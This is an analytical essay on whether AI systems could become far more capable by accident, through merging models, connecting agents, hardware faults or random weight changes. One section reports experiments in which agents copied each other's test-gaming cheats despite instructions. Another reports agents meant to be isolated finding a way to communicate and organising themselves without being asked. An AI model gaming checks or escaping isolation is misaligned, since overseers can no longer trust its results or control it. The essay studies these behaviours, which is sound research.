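| 6 | 100% | +0.74 |
| 12 | 100% | +1.02 |

Averaging many models probably cancels much of what each one's tuning did badly. But the benefit soon levels off. *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when researchers merge k randomly chosen models, the average loss follows

loss = floor + A / (k + b),

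where A and b are constants for a base model of a given size and b is small. If b is zero, merging ten models removes 90 per cent of the gap between a single tuned model and the floor, and no number of further models gets below it. A larger base model has a lower floor. The formula describes averages, so an unusually good group can still do better than it predicts.

A single benchmark can be misleading. When Hitit and colleagues used one of their more elaborate methods to merge all 12 versions of the smallest model, its average score fell by about 2.5 points, but it improved by 13 per cent on a test of reasoning about physical objects, the largest gain on any task in the study.

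### Can a merge have an ability that no parent has?

*On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (Zhou and Rodolà, 2026) reports the most direct test. It used activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. One parent model had learned to classify that activity, and the other to answer questions about the instructions behind it. The researchers asked each parent to find a secret word that the model under examination was hiding, which neither had learned to do. Neither parent succeeded more than 9.5 per cent of the time. A model trained on both parents' tasks together found the word 23.7 per cent of the time, so combining the skills produced more ability than either parent had.

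Zhou and Rodolà found that merging two parent models recovered little of the gain from joint training. Success rates across all their merges ranged from 6.2 to 12.6 per cent. The best merge was about three percentage points above the better parent, and its success rate was about half that of joint training.

Most of the shortfall arises because mixtures of two task vectors all lie in one plane, and most of the change made by joint training lay outside it. The best mixture of the parents' vectors reproduced only 37 per cent of that change, measured by squared length, and 30 per cent in a second model family. Adding only the missing part to the base model had no effect. When the researchers added it gradually to the best mixture, success rose almost linearly, with no threshold.

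An ability survived merging well when both parents already had it, but faded quickly when only one did. These experiments merged small add-on sets of weights, not whole models, and covered only two kinds of ability. Their results do not contradict those of Akiba and colleagues, whose parent models had all the mathematics and Japanese that the task required. The secret-word task seems to have needed something that the parents could have learned only by training on both tasks at once.

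A search can go beyond combinations of the original models' weights by adding random changes and keeping the helpful ones. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging to Evolution*, applied this to a merge of ten tuned models. In each of ten rounds, they tested ten randomly altered copies and moved the weights towards the copies that scored best. The results were competitive with other merging methods.

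### Selection, luck and accidents

Most of the successful merges came from a search. Wortsman and colleagues kept 14 of 58 models, Ilharco and colleagues chose from 427, and Akiba and colleagues ran 1,000 trials. *Souper-Model* (2025) used benchmark results to choose which models to average, and reached the best published score on a test of how well models call software functions. An accidental merge would be a single attempt, with nobody to discard a bad result. If one random merge in 500 were excellent, a thousand attempts would produce about two, but a single accident would have a 0.2 per cent chance of producing one.

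Gains over the best parent have mostly been small: 0.16 points for the photograph soup, half a point for the search through 427 models and about three for the secret-word task. Hitit and colleagues report an average gain of 1.1 points for merges of 12 models. That figure is probably too high, because in their own results 44 per cent of the individual tuned models beat the one they treat as best. For one of their four base models, no merge of four or more versions beat it.

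The 25-point gain in Japanese mathematics is the exception, and it depended on each parent model having abilities the other lacked. *Darwin Family* (2026), which also used evolutionary search to merge models, found little or no improvement when the parents had similar strengths or were already close to their best on the target test. A leading general model can already do mathematics in Japanese, so this kind of merge would improve it less.

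Hitit and colleagues' merges of randomly grouped models are the closest thing to accidental merges with published scores, and merging two models made no difference on average. Akiba and colleagues also describe Automerger, a program that repeatedly merged two models picked at random from the top 20 on a public leaderboard. They expected the merged models to get better at the leaderboard's tests but not better in general. Automerger's creator was more interested in learning how merging works than in building better models. Even here, a person chose compatible models and deliberately started a merging program. None of these studies reports an accidental merge that made a model much more capable.

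An unforeseen ability is more likely to come from the many people who merge models deliberately. Merging needs no further training, and by 2024 merged models dominated one public leaderboard. Together, hobbyists can try thousands of combinations and share the best ones, so they might find an ability that none of them was looking for.

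## Could many connected systems become one far more capable system by accident?

Merging works only for models with compatible weights. Connecting systems is much easier, because they only have to exchange messages, and companies already do it on a large scale. If connection alone could produce a leap in ability, it might happen by accident.

### Networks that "wake up"

Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993) lists four ways greater-than-human intelligence might arise. One is that large computer networks "and their associated users" might "wake up" as superhumanly intelligent entities. Vinge thought the triggering event would probably be unexpected, perhaps even to the researchers who caused it, since they might only have been adjusting some settings. If everyday objects contained networked computers by then, it might seem as if all our machines had woken at once.

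Vinge counted the internet's millions of users as intelligent parts of the network, though he offered no step-by-step mechanism for how the network could become far more capable. Such a network would only have to organise the intelligence it already has, rather than create it. This makes his suggestion more plausible than Fredric Brown's story of joined computers, but less relevant to whether machines could become far more capable without people.

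In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom described a more careful version. He imagined many people improving the web over many years, with better search, better ways to represent data, more capable software agents and better rules for how they interact. The web might eventually have everything it needed for superintelligence, including computing power, except one crucial ingredient. When somebody added that ingredient, the system could improve explosively. This is another example of an overhang. People would build nearly all of the system on purpose, and Bostrom noted that the scenario overlaps with the ordinary route of developing general AI. The result could still be an accident, because whoever added the last ingredient might not know it was the last.

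The obvious objection is that connection alone does not create ability. Suppose n copies of an agent work on a problem separately, each solves it with probability p, and somebody always recognises a correct answer. Then

chance that the group succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each copy independently has a 10 per cent chance of solving a problem, at least one of 20 copies will solve it about 88 per cent of the time. If each copy has no chance, any number of copies will fail. Vinge made a similar point about speed when he asked whether a dog's mind, running very fast, would produce any human insight in a thousand years of thought. A group can do something that none of its members can do only if they have different skills or information, or work in a way that lets one member build on another's partial result.

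### Patchwork AGI

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose that general ability may first appear in a group of agents with different skills, where no agent has it alone. They call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis. It builds on the work of Eric Drexler, who argued in 2019 that superintelligent abilities were more likely to come from many coordinated services, each limited to certain tasks, than from a single agent.

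The process starts because leading models are too expensive for most jobs, so businesses often choose cheaper ones that are good enough. Developers also surround a model with software and tools that suit it to one field, which sometimes makes it worse in others. This produces many agents with different strengths. An agent that receives a task it does badly can pass it to one with the right skill or tool. If no single agent can do the whole task, they can divide it up or reframe it. Shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent make this easier by giving agents a common way to find tools, find each other and exchange work.

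Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a group of AI agents producing a financial report. Agent A receives the request and plans the work. Agent B searches for market news and company filings, and Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends. Agent A then combines the results into a summary. The group can analyse a company's finances, although no member could do so alone.

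This example shows how abilities can add up, but it is a weak example of a surprising gain, because a single agent can already search the web, read documents and run code. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) reports that one agent with a library of skills can come close to a group's performance while using far fewer tokens and less time. Beyond a certain library size, the agent became worse at picking the right skill, mainly because many of the skills were similar. Arranging the library in a hierarchy reduced the problem. A patchwork is therefore most useful when a task needs many similar skills, or when its members have access to things a single agent cannot get, such as another company's private data.

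The hypothesis also relied on a weakness in individual models that has since shrunk. Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models could not complete software tasks that take a person three hours, but Claude Mythos Preview has since far exceeded that limit. A single agent might therefore reach general intelligence before any patchwork of agents does. But stronger agents can also make a group more capable.

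How fast a patchwork could form depends largely on how much it costs to connect agents. If companies find it difficult and expensive to put agents to work, the network stays sparse. Tomašev and colleagues compare this to the adoption of electricity and information technology, when measured productivity fell at first and firms had to reorganise before they saw much benefit. But if common standards made connecting agents almost free, the network could grow faster than the safety measures for it.

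Tomašev and colleagues think general ability might arrive gradually, as agents accumulate skills, or suddenly, if somebody introduced a much better orchestrator (a program or agent that divides up and assigns work). The new orchestrator would correspond to Bostrom's last ingredient, since the other agents would already exist. An automated process might produce the orchestrator instead, or the agents might not need one. The group could also include people, as in Vinge's version. Tomašev and colleagues would still call it a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the goals and gave people only narrow jobs. They stress that they are describing a future network, not the present one.

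### Groups and single agents at equal cost

A group of agents can look better than a single agent just because it uses more computing power. To avoid this, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave single agents and groups the same computing budget, tools and instructions in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and organisation, with at most four agents in a group. In independent groups, the agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs without comparing them. In centralised groups an orchestrator directed the other agents, in decentralised groups all the agents discussed the task, and hybrid groups did both.

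The table gives the single agent's success rate on each kind of task and how much the best and worst forms of group changed it. Changes are relative to the single agent's rate, so a rise from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent appears as +81 per cent.

| Task | Single agent | Best form of group | Worst form of group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
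| Common office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Tasks on a computer's command line | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing faults in software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

On average, groups did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents, but they did very well on financial analysis because it divides naturally into parts. One agent could study news and regulation while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. A single agent searched for one thing at a time and ran out of steps before it had covered enough. The patchwork example involves the same kind of task, so it is unusually favourable to groups.

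Planning in Minecraft does not divide this way, because each action depends on the one before. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralised group assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. Only the third agent did anything necessary, and the agents' messages used up tokens the group needed for thinking.

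Kim and colleagues found that grouping agents tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. This is only a tendency, since discussion improved results on the office tasks even though single agents already did well on them, and the statistical model behind the threshold explains less than 40 per cent of the variation in results. Still, the finding suggests that connecting strong agents adds little on tasks they can already mostly do, so any leap in capability would have to come on tasks they usually fail.

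Errors also spread differently depending on how a group is organised. One way to measure this is

error ratio = (1 − group's success rate) / (1 − single agent's success rate).

Independent groups succeeded 37.0 per cent of the time on average, compared with 46.6 per cent for single agents, so they failed about 1.18 times as often (63.0 per cent against 53.4). Kim and colleagues also estimated how much extra work the agents' failures to coordinate caused. On this measure, where a single agent scores 1, independent groups scored 17.2 and centralised groups 4.4. Centralised groups did better because their orchestrators could check each agent's work before using it. The score of 17.2 measures wasted effort, and the independent groups' final answers were wrong only slightly more often than a single agent's.

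Passing messages can also lose information. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, explain this with a standard theorem, the data processing inequality. Let C be everything a single agent has in view, M a message that an agent writes from it, and Y the correct answer. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary may leave out a useful fact, but it can't contain more information about the answer than the material it summarises.

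Tran and Kiela tested this on questions that require linking several facts, such as where the director of a particular film was born. They gave single agents and groups of agents the same number of tokens for reasoning. Single agents did best, or were statistically tied for best, at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which left no room for useful reasoning. Tran and Kiela expect groups to become competitive when the context is so long or cluttered that a single agent overlooks things.

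The theorem does not rule out gains from connection. It assumes that the single agent has everything the group has, which is untrue if the members have different training or data. It also doesn't account for the work of using information. A model may be unable to solve a mathematical problem even when the problem statement contains all the information needed to determine the answer.

Adding more copies of the same model helps even less reliably. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), models with 7 or 8 billion weights got worse as the researchers added agents. Models with about 70 billion weights improved up to a point, then their scores fell sharply on reasoning tasks and more gently on tests of knowledge. This counts against the simplest version of Vinge's idea, in which a network becomes intelligent because it is large.

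### Answers that no member found alone

Groups can do much better if they learn how to work together. In *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*, Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) formed a team from three older models, o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3. They avoided stronger models because those would have had too little room to improve on the tests.

The team practised on 15 mathematics competition problems. After each round, o3-mini read the transcripts and proposed changes to the members' roles, the order of discussion and who saw which messages. The researchers kept up to ten of these procedures and used them unchanged on five sets of new mathematics and physics problems. For each problem, the team tried every procedure and o3-mini chose among the answers.

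| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Majority vote among the three models | 47.3% |
| Best single model | 48.8% |
| Debate among the three models | 52.7% |
| o3-mini playing every role itself, with about as much computing power as the team | 58.7% |
| A perfect choice among the models' separate answers | 59.0% |
| Team using the learned procedures | 66.7% |

The team scored higher than it would have by always picking the best of its members' separate answers, so it solved some problems that no member had solved alone. On one of these problems, all three models first gave wrong answers. o3-mini had the right approach but had miscounted, DeepSeek-V3 corrected the count, and Claude Sonnet 4 checked the correction.

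Part of this advantage comes from extra attempts, because the team produced up to ten answers, while the perfect choice was made from only three. The comparison with o3-mini playing every role is fairer. The team led by eight percentage points there, but the two tied on the hardest of the five sets.

A second team, which worked on general knowledge and logic, gained almost nothing. It scored 72.8 per cent, while one of its members working alone with similar computing power scored 72.1. The team's discussions produced at least one correct answer to 87.9 per cent of the questions, but the team often chose a wrong one. Across eight sets of problems, teams generally improved most over their best member where outside models could most easily tell correct reasoning from incorrect. If this pattern holds for stronger models, connected agents should gain most in subjects like mathematics, where a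 good argument is easy to recognise.

People have since built far larger groups. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes how an unreleased Claude model coordinated about 60 other agents in August 2026 while proving a new result related to the Riemann hypothesis. The following month, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to produce its proof on the Navier–Stokes equations. These results show that large groups can do extraordinary work, but not how much the organisation contributed, since that would take a comparison with a single agent given the same computing power. People also set up both groups deliberately, and the second wrote about 130 billion tokens, which one outside estimate said would cost several million to about ten million dollars at list prices.

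### How behaviour spreads through a network

Agents can also pick up behaviour from one another without anyone planning it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments, with about 20,000 agents, on how cheating spreads. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade any trick to get past the test and allowed the agent to stop and report the fault.

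When agents based on one OpenAI model worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, the agents could read a record of their teammates' programs, and 94 per cent of those who saw a cheat that the system had accepted cheated too. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly all the cheats, about a third of the agents who saw a cheat still cheated.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Each agent could see the latest work of six neighbours, but not whether the system had accepted it. In networks without posted warnings, 11 per cent of agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat and 30 per cent three rounds later. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

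Cheating spread less when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, with only 12 per cent of agents cheating after three rounds. It did not carry over when the networks moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Behaviour also differed between models. Claude Opus 5.5, which Vaid tested in teams, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

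These experiments show that a network can behave very differently from its members without necessarily becoming more capable. The agents' weights never changed, and some agents could already write the cheat when they worked alone. The network mainly spread the willingness to use it. Agents often said they copied a teammate's cheat because the system had accepted it. Vaid acknowledges that seeing working code may also have taught some agents a method.

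A useful technique could spread in the same way. If one agent in a network of 256 discovered how to do a task and all the others copied it, the share able to do the task would rise from 0.4 to 100 per cent. An observer might see a sudden jump, although the best agent would be no better than before. The others could surpass the best agent only if they improved the technique as they passed it on. People do this with knowledge, and the mathematics team did it within a single problem, but Vaid's experiments did not test it.

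### What would be accidental?

Developers build agents to use tools, exchange messages and delegate work, so connecting them is hardly an accident. But developers may fail to plan for a particular group of agents or for what it can do. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, judged that together the agents reached milestones they probably could not have reached alone. This is the closest known case to an accidental gain from connection, but the judgement rests on the investigators' reading of the records, without a controlled comparison. The agents also organised themselves deliberately, although no person had asked them to. The case does not suggest that connection alone can make a network intelligent.

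Developers also cannot test every group that their agents might join. Twenty agents can form 190 pairs and more than a million groups of two or more. Testing pairs finds most unwanted interactions between features of ordinary programs, but nobody has shown that this works for agents. When the agents belong to different companies, nobody may be responsible for testing them together. Cost offers some protection, since a company would notice if its own agents ran up a bill of several million dollars. In an open market, though, thousands of customers could each pay a small part of the bill without knowing about the rest.

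The evidence gives little reason to expect a large leap in capability from chance connections. Groups in the controlled experiments gained nothing on average, and the clear gains came when the organisation suited the task. A sudden improvement in organisation is a more plausible cause of a leap. The three models in the mathematics team scored 14 points higher with learned procedures than in an ordinary debate, partly because they used more computing power. If a company released a much better orchestrator into a network of millions of agents, many of them could benefit within days. Its developers would have meant to assign work more efficiently, but they might not know what the whole network could now do.

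Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for this by tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents complete and looking for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of work. Anyone doing this would need to see the traffic between different companies' agents, which the companies might not want to share.

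## Could a hardware fault or other physical accident make an AI more capable?

A hardware fault or other physical accident can change the numbers stored in a computer or make its calculations come out wrong. This could make an AI system more capable only if a random change happened to be useful and the change lasted.

### What goes wrong in the hardware

A computer stores every number as a row of bits, each of which is 0 or 1. When a particle of radiation strikes a memory chip, it can turn a 0 into a 1 or the reverse, which engineers call a bit flip. Many language models store their weights in a format called bfloat16, which has 16 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent E and seven for the fraction f. The value of an ordinary number is

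value = ± 2^(E − 127) × (1 + f/128).

For a weight of 0.5, E is 126 and f is 0. A single flip could change it as follows.

| Bit that flips | New value of the weight |
|---|---|
| Last bit of the fraction | 0.504 |
| First bit of the fraction | 0.75 |
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Lowest bit of the exponent | 1 |
| Second-highest bit of the exponent | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Highest bit of the exponent | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

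Most of these changes would make no noticeable difference to a model with a trillion weights. The last one could wreck it, because any input of 2 or more would push the result past the largest number the format can hold, and invalid values would then spread through the rest of the calculation. Damage like this is easy to find. *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (Yao, 2026) describes a repair method that begins by comparing the largest weight in each block with the typical one, and reduces any that are far too large.

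*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that wrong results in large training runs usually come from hidden defects in the chips. A defective chip may work correctly at first, then miscalculate at certain temperatures or under heavy use, without any error message. Meta blamed such faults for six interruptions in 54 days when it trained Llama 3 405B on about 16,000 chips, or roughly one for every 400 years of chip time. Google estimated that one fault occurred every week or two while it trained its Gemini models.

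Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud company's tests for this reason. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained identical models on both. Their software made all healthy machines produce exactly the same numbers, so any difference had to come from the fault. On the worst machine, about 3 per cent of the values from one type of calculation were wrong. On several machines, some values were off by more than a hundred times their correct size.

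The effect on training was much smaller. Each training step calculates a gradient, which measures how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. The faults never altered the gradient by more than about 5 per cent in a single step. Over longer periods of pretraining, the loss stayed close to that of the healthy machine, although the two sets of weights gradually drifted apart. Most models fine-tuned on faulty machines also performed about as well as those fine-tuned on the healthy one. On some machines, however, the loss suddenly spiked, and in some cases this ruined the model.

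Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, describe similar effects, including invalid numbers, brief spikes in loss and lasting drift. In experiments on models with up to 1.3 billion weights, they effectively remedied these problems by repeating the latest training step whenever a suspicious change appeared.

### Why a random change rarely helps

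Suppose an accident moves a model's weights by a small amount δ, a list with one entry for each weight. The loss then changes by approximately

change in loss ≈ g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where g is the gradient and H contains the curvatures, which describe how the slope changes as one moves. The first term can raise or lower the loss. The second usually raises it, because training has brought the weights to something like the floor of a valley, where most directions lead uphill.

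The best step of length r goes straight down the slope, and its first term lowers the loss by |g| × r. A random step of the same length divides its movement among N directions, where N is the number of weights. The squares of the N parts have to add up to r², so the part that lies along the slope is typically r/√N. The first term is therefore about

± |g| × r / √N.

For a trillion weights, √N is a million. If the best step lowered the loss by 0.01, a random step of the same length would typically change it by 0.00000001, and would be as likely to raise it as to lower it. The curvature would then raise the loss further. A longer random step would not help, because doubling the length doubles the first change but quadruples the increase from curvature.

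Even many attempts would gain little. The best of a thousand random steps would typically achieve about three millionths of what the best possible step achieves, and the best of a million about five millionths. The chance that one random step achieves even 1 per cent of that is about one in 10^21,700,000.

This calculation applies to small changes, so it does not cover a weight that jumps to 10³⁸. It also concerns the loss, which is an average over all kinds of text, so a change that does not lower it could still help with a particular task.

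### Random changes that do help

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, found that random changes are much more likely to succeed than the calculation suggests. They made 500 copies of each pretrained Qwen2.5 model they tested, added a small random number to every weight in each copy, and counted the copies that did at least as well as the original. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, no copy of the half-billion-weight model did so, but 64 per cent of the copies of the 32-billion-weight model did. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, the share rose from 8 to 60 per cent.

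The amount of noise explains part of the difference. If the typical change to each weight is σ, the whole step is about σ√N long. This cancels the √N in the formula, so the useful part is about |g| × σ whatever the size of the model. Gan and Isola's main measurements used a σ of 0.005, which gives a step of about 900 for 32 billion weights. A bit flip that changes one weight from 0.5 to 0.75 is a step of only 0.25. The larger models evidently tolerated the longer step, although it might be expected to do a lot of damage through curvature.

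The results also depend on the choice of test. Pretraining finds weights that predict many kinds of text well on average, which may leave room to improve at one task by getting worse at others. Consistent with this, the altered copies that improved most on one task tended to do worse on others. Gan and Isola also cite work suggesting that a small number of directions account for most of the improvement in fine-tuning. If so, a random step is more likely to help than if it had to match one exact direction among billions.

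To get large gains, however, Gan and Isola had to test thousands of altered copies on practice problems, keep the best 50 and combine their answers by vote. With a model of three billion weights, this corrected the answers to 12.3 per cent of the GSM8K test problems. For another 19.0 per cent, the original model had already produced the right number but in the wrong format. The method failed on models without pretraining and hardly helped very small ones.

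Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains without changing any weights. They added random numbers to a model's scores for possible next tokens, keeping each set of numbers fixed from one problem to the next. Then they selected the best sets and held a vote as before. They tested a model with 7 billion weights on MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

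| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Original model, one answer | 63.3% |
| Random changes to all weights, then selection and a vote | 74.7% |
| Original model, many answers and a vote | 77.7% |
| Random changes to the token scores, then selection and a vote | 81.3% |

The two methods with random changes tested the same number of variants. With five times as many, changing the weights reached 80.7 per cent. When the researchers merged the variants into a single model soup instead of letting them vote, it scored 62.0 per cent, slightly worse than the original. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from having many different answers and a good way to choose among them. Dufour and colleagues do not rule out that there are better weights close to the original ones, and the largest language model they tested had 7 billion weights.

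Evolution strategies select repeatedly, much as Wang and colleagues did when they refined a merged model. In each round, a program updates the weights using the scores of many randomly altered copies:

new weights = old weights + step size × average of (score × random change).

A single random change reveals almost nothing about which way to go, but the program can find a direction by averaging many changes, then repeat the process from the new position. Gan and Isola cite a 2025 study in which this method rivalled leading forms of reinforcement learning for post-training language models.

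These experiments make it more plausible that a large model could keep working after a random disturbance, and even improve slightly at something. But a cosmic ray does not add noise of similar size to every weight, and nobody tests thousands of accidentally damaged copies to find the best.

### A small edit with a large effect

A tiny change to a model's weights can greatly improve its performance if a single fault is holding it back. In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported an experiment with Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that tended to reason in circles. On MATH-500, 93 per cent of its answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. The researchers let GPT-6 Astra inspect and edit the model's weights by writing programs, without using gradients. Astra changed 131,072 weights, about 0.015 per cent of the total. The model's score rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent, and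 the share of answers that reached the limit fell to 33 per cent.

Syed (2026) analysed the edit in *A Bias in Disguise*. In each of two layers, Astra had taken one component of the combined signal from 64 units and multiplied it by −5, which reversed and amplified it. That component was about 50% stronger when the model was looping.

Syed then tried to stop the loops with ordinary training, changing only a small number of weights. The table gives average scores on MATH-500, with a limit of 4,096 tokens for the versions that reasoned at length.

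| Version of the model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Original | 15.4% |
| 140 weights changed, at positions chosen using gradients | 39.0% |
| 1,398 weights changed, at positions chosen using gradients | 42.9% |
| 1,398 weights changed, at random positions | 16.3% |
| 139,750 weights changed, at random positions | 43.4% |
| Original, with long reasoning switched off | 41.0% |

The last row shows that the original model could already solve about as many problems as the best edited versions in the table. Its long reasoning had lowered its score, and anyone could have avoided this by switching that reasoning off. But the edits can do more than restore this score. When Syed combined Astra's edit with a half-strength version of the largest gradient-chosen edit and allowed the full 32,768 tokens, the model solved 62.2 per cent of the problems, compared with 52.1 per cent for Astra's edit alone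 in the same test.

The rows with random positions are especially relevant to accidents, because a hardware fault would change weights at random positions to random values. Changing 1,398 weights at random positions hardly helped, even though training had optimized their new values. With a hundred times as many weights, the positions no longer mattered much, but training still had to find the values.

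Even deliberate edits to a model's weights are unreliable. In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), Astra made 16 further attempts to edit two models and kept the original weights in six of them. Three attempts to improve the small model's mathematics raised its score by 29.45, 27.30 and 5.00 points. The best of these edits changed only 1,023 values, while the worst changed more than a million. On the other model, which has 9 billion weights, no edit gained more than about three points on the final tests. One edit scored almost 30 points higher than the original on practice problems but slightly lower on the final tests.

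Astra also did not significantly improve Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely got stuck in loops, according to *Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей* (2026). The model made ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra, which no single local fault explained.

It is unclear how well Astra understood what it was changing. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that a model may find a helpful edit by searching rather than by understanding the network. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Hindustan Times that Astra had probably learned the skill from earlier experiments by people. Either way, Astra could test its ideas and discard the ones that failed.

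An accident would be most likely to help a model like Qwen3.5-0.8B, if a single obstacle blocked a useful ability and a fault happened to remove it. However, developers have good reason to look for such obstacles, and removing one can take little data and training. Syed largely stopped the loops by training the model on 50 of its own correct answers for about two minutes on one chip.

### Circuits that made use of their surroundings

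Unplanned physical effects have helped machines do new things, though only in experiments that selected for results. The best-known example is a circuit that Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved in the 1990s on a chip whose internal connections a computer can rearrange. A genetic algorithm produced random variations of a circuit design, kept the better ones and varied them again. It scored each design by how well it worked on the real chip, not in a simulation (Thompson, 1996, *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*).

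After thousands of generations, the circuit could tell a 1-kilohertz signal from a 10-kilohertz one without a clock or any external components, according to Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021). An engineer would normally use a clock to time the signals. The design filled a 10-by-10 block of cells, many of which were unnecessary. But a few cells affected the circuit's performance even though no wiring path led from them to the working part, presumably through some physical property of the chip.

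Nobody had planned to use that property, and each variation in the design was random. But Thompson had chosen the ability to tell the signals apart as the goal, and the algorithm had selected for it in every generation.

Jon Bird and Paul Layzell later used a similar method to try to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regularly repeating signal. One of the evolved circuits instead worked as a radio, picking up a repeating signal from a nearby computer and amplifying it. This counted as success because the algorithm rewarded a repeating output, whatever its source.

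*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* explains why real-world tests allow such results. A circuit can exploit any stable feature of its surroundings, even one the experimenters did not think to mention. This is especially likely when the experimenters drop the usual rules of electronic design, which keep each part's behaviour predictable.

The radio is probably the closest real case to an unforeseen ability arising from a physical accident, since nobody had asked for a receiver and the computer happened to be nearby. But the circuit became a receiver only because the algorithm kept selecting designs that picked up the computer's signal more strongly. The ability was also narrow, because the circuit would have had nothing to amplify with the computer switched off.

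### A reversed sign

A software accident at OpenAI had a similar effect on a language model. In 2019 the company's researchers were fine-tuning GPT-2 to write text that people would rate highly. The training procedure gave each text a reward of roughly

reward = predicted human rating − β × drift,

where drift measures how far the model has moved from its original way of writing, and β sets the size of the penalty. The penalty keeps the text fluent. While reorganising the code, someone accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would normally have produced gibberish, because the model would have earned more by drifting further. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the reward became

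reward = −predicted human rating − β × drift.

The model therefore learned to write fluent text that people would rate as badly as possible. The raters were told to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model wrote that. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem when it had finished.

The bug was an accident, but the behaviour came from training, which repeatedly rewarded the model for moving towards the wrong goal. GPT-2 could already write fluent English, and its pretraining text had presumably included explicit material. The accident changed how the model used its abilities, and there is no sign that it made the model more capable in general.

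### Who would keep a lucky fault?

A helpful fault would also have to last. Companies run many copies of a model from the same stored weights. If a bit flip improved one copy in memory, the improvement would disappear when an operator restarted that copy, and the others would never have it. A flip in the stored file would last longer, but routine checks for damaged files could reveal it.

The safeguards used in training would remove accidents that improve a model as well as those that harm it. Ma and colleagues describe how a cloud company tests its machines by training a small language model on them and comparing the results with known correct values. A machine that made the model better would also fail this test. Repeating suspicious training steps, as Altenbernd and colleagues recommend, would also undo a sudden improvement.

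The faults most likely to change a model permanently are small ones during pretraining, because the weights can drift while the loss looks normal. The effect might resemble that of training the same model with a different random seed. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments on long addition, the seed alone could determine whether a network succeeded, so a silent fault could perhaps make a model succeed where it would otherwise have failed.

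That would be a real gain in ability caused by a physical accident, but a developer could get as large a gain by changing the seed, and the gain would be no more likely than a loss. Suppose 30 per cent of seeds produce a certain ability, and a fault early in training has the same effect as drawing a new seed. There is then a 21 per cent chance that the fault gives the model the ability when it would otherwise have lacked it (0.7 × 0.3), and the same chance that the fault removes the ability when the model would otherwise have had it (0.3 × 0.7).
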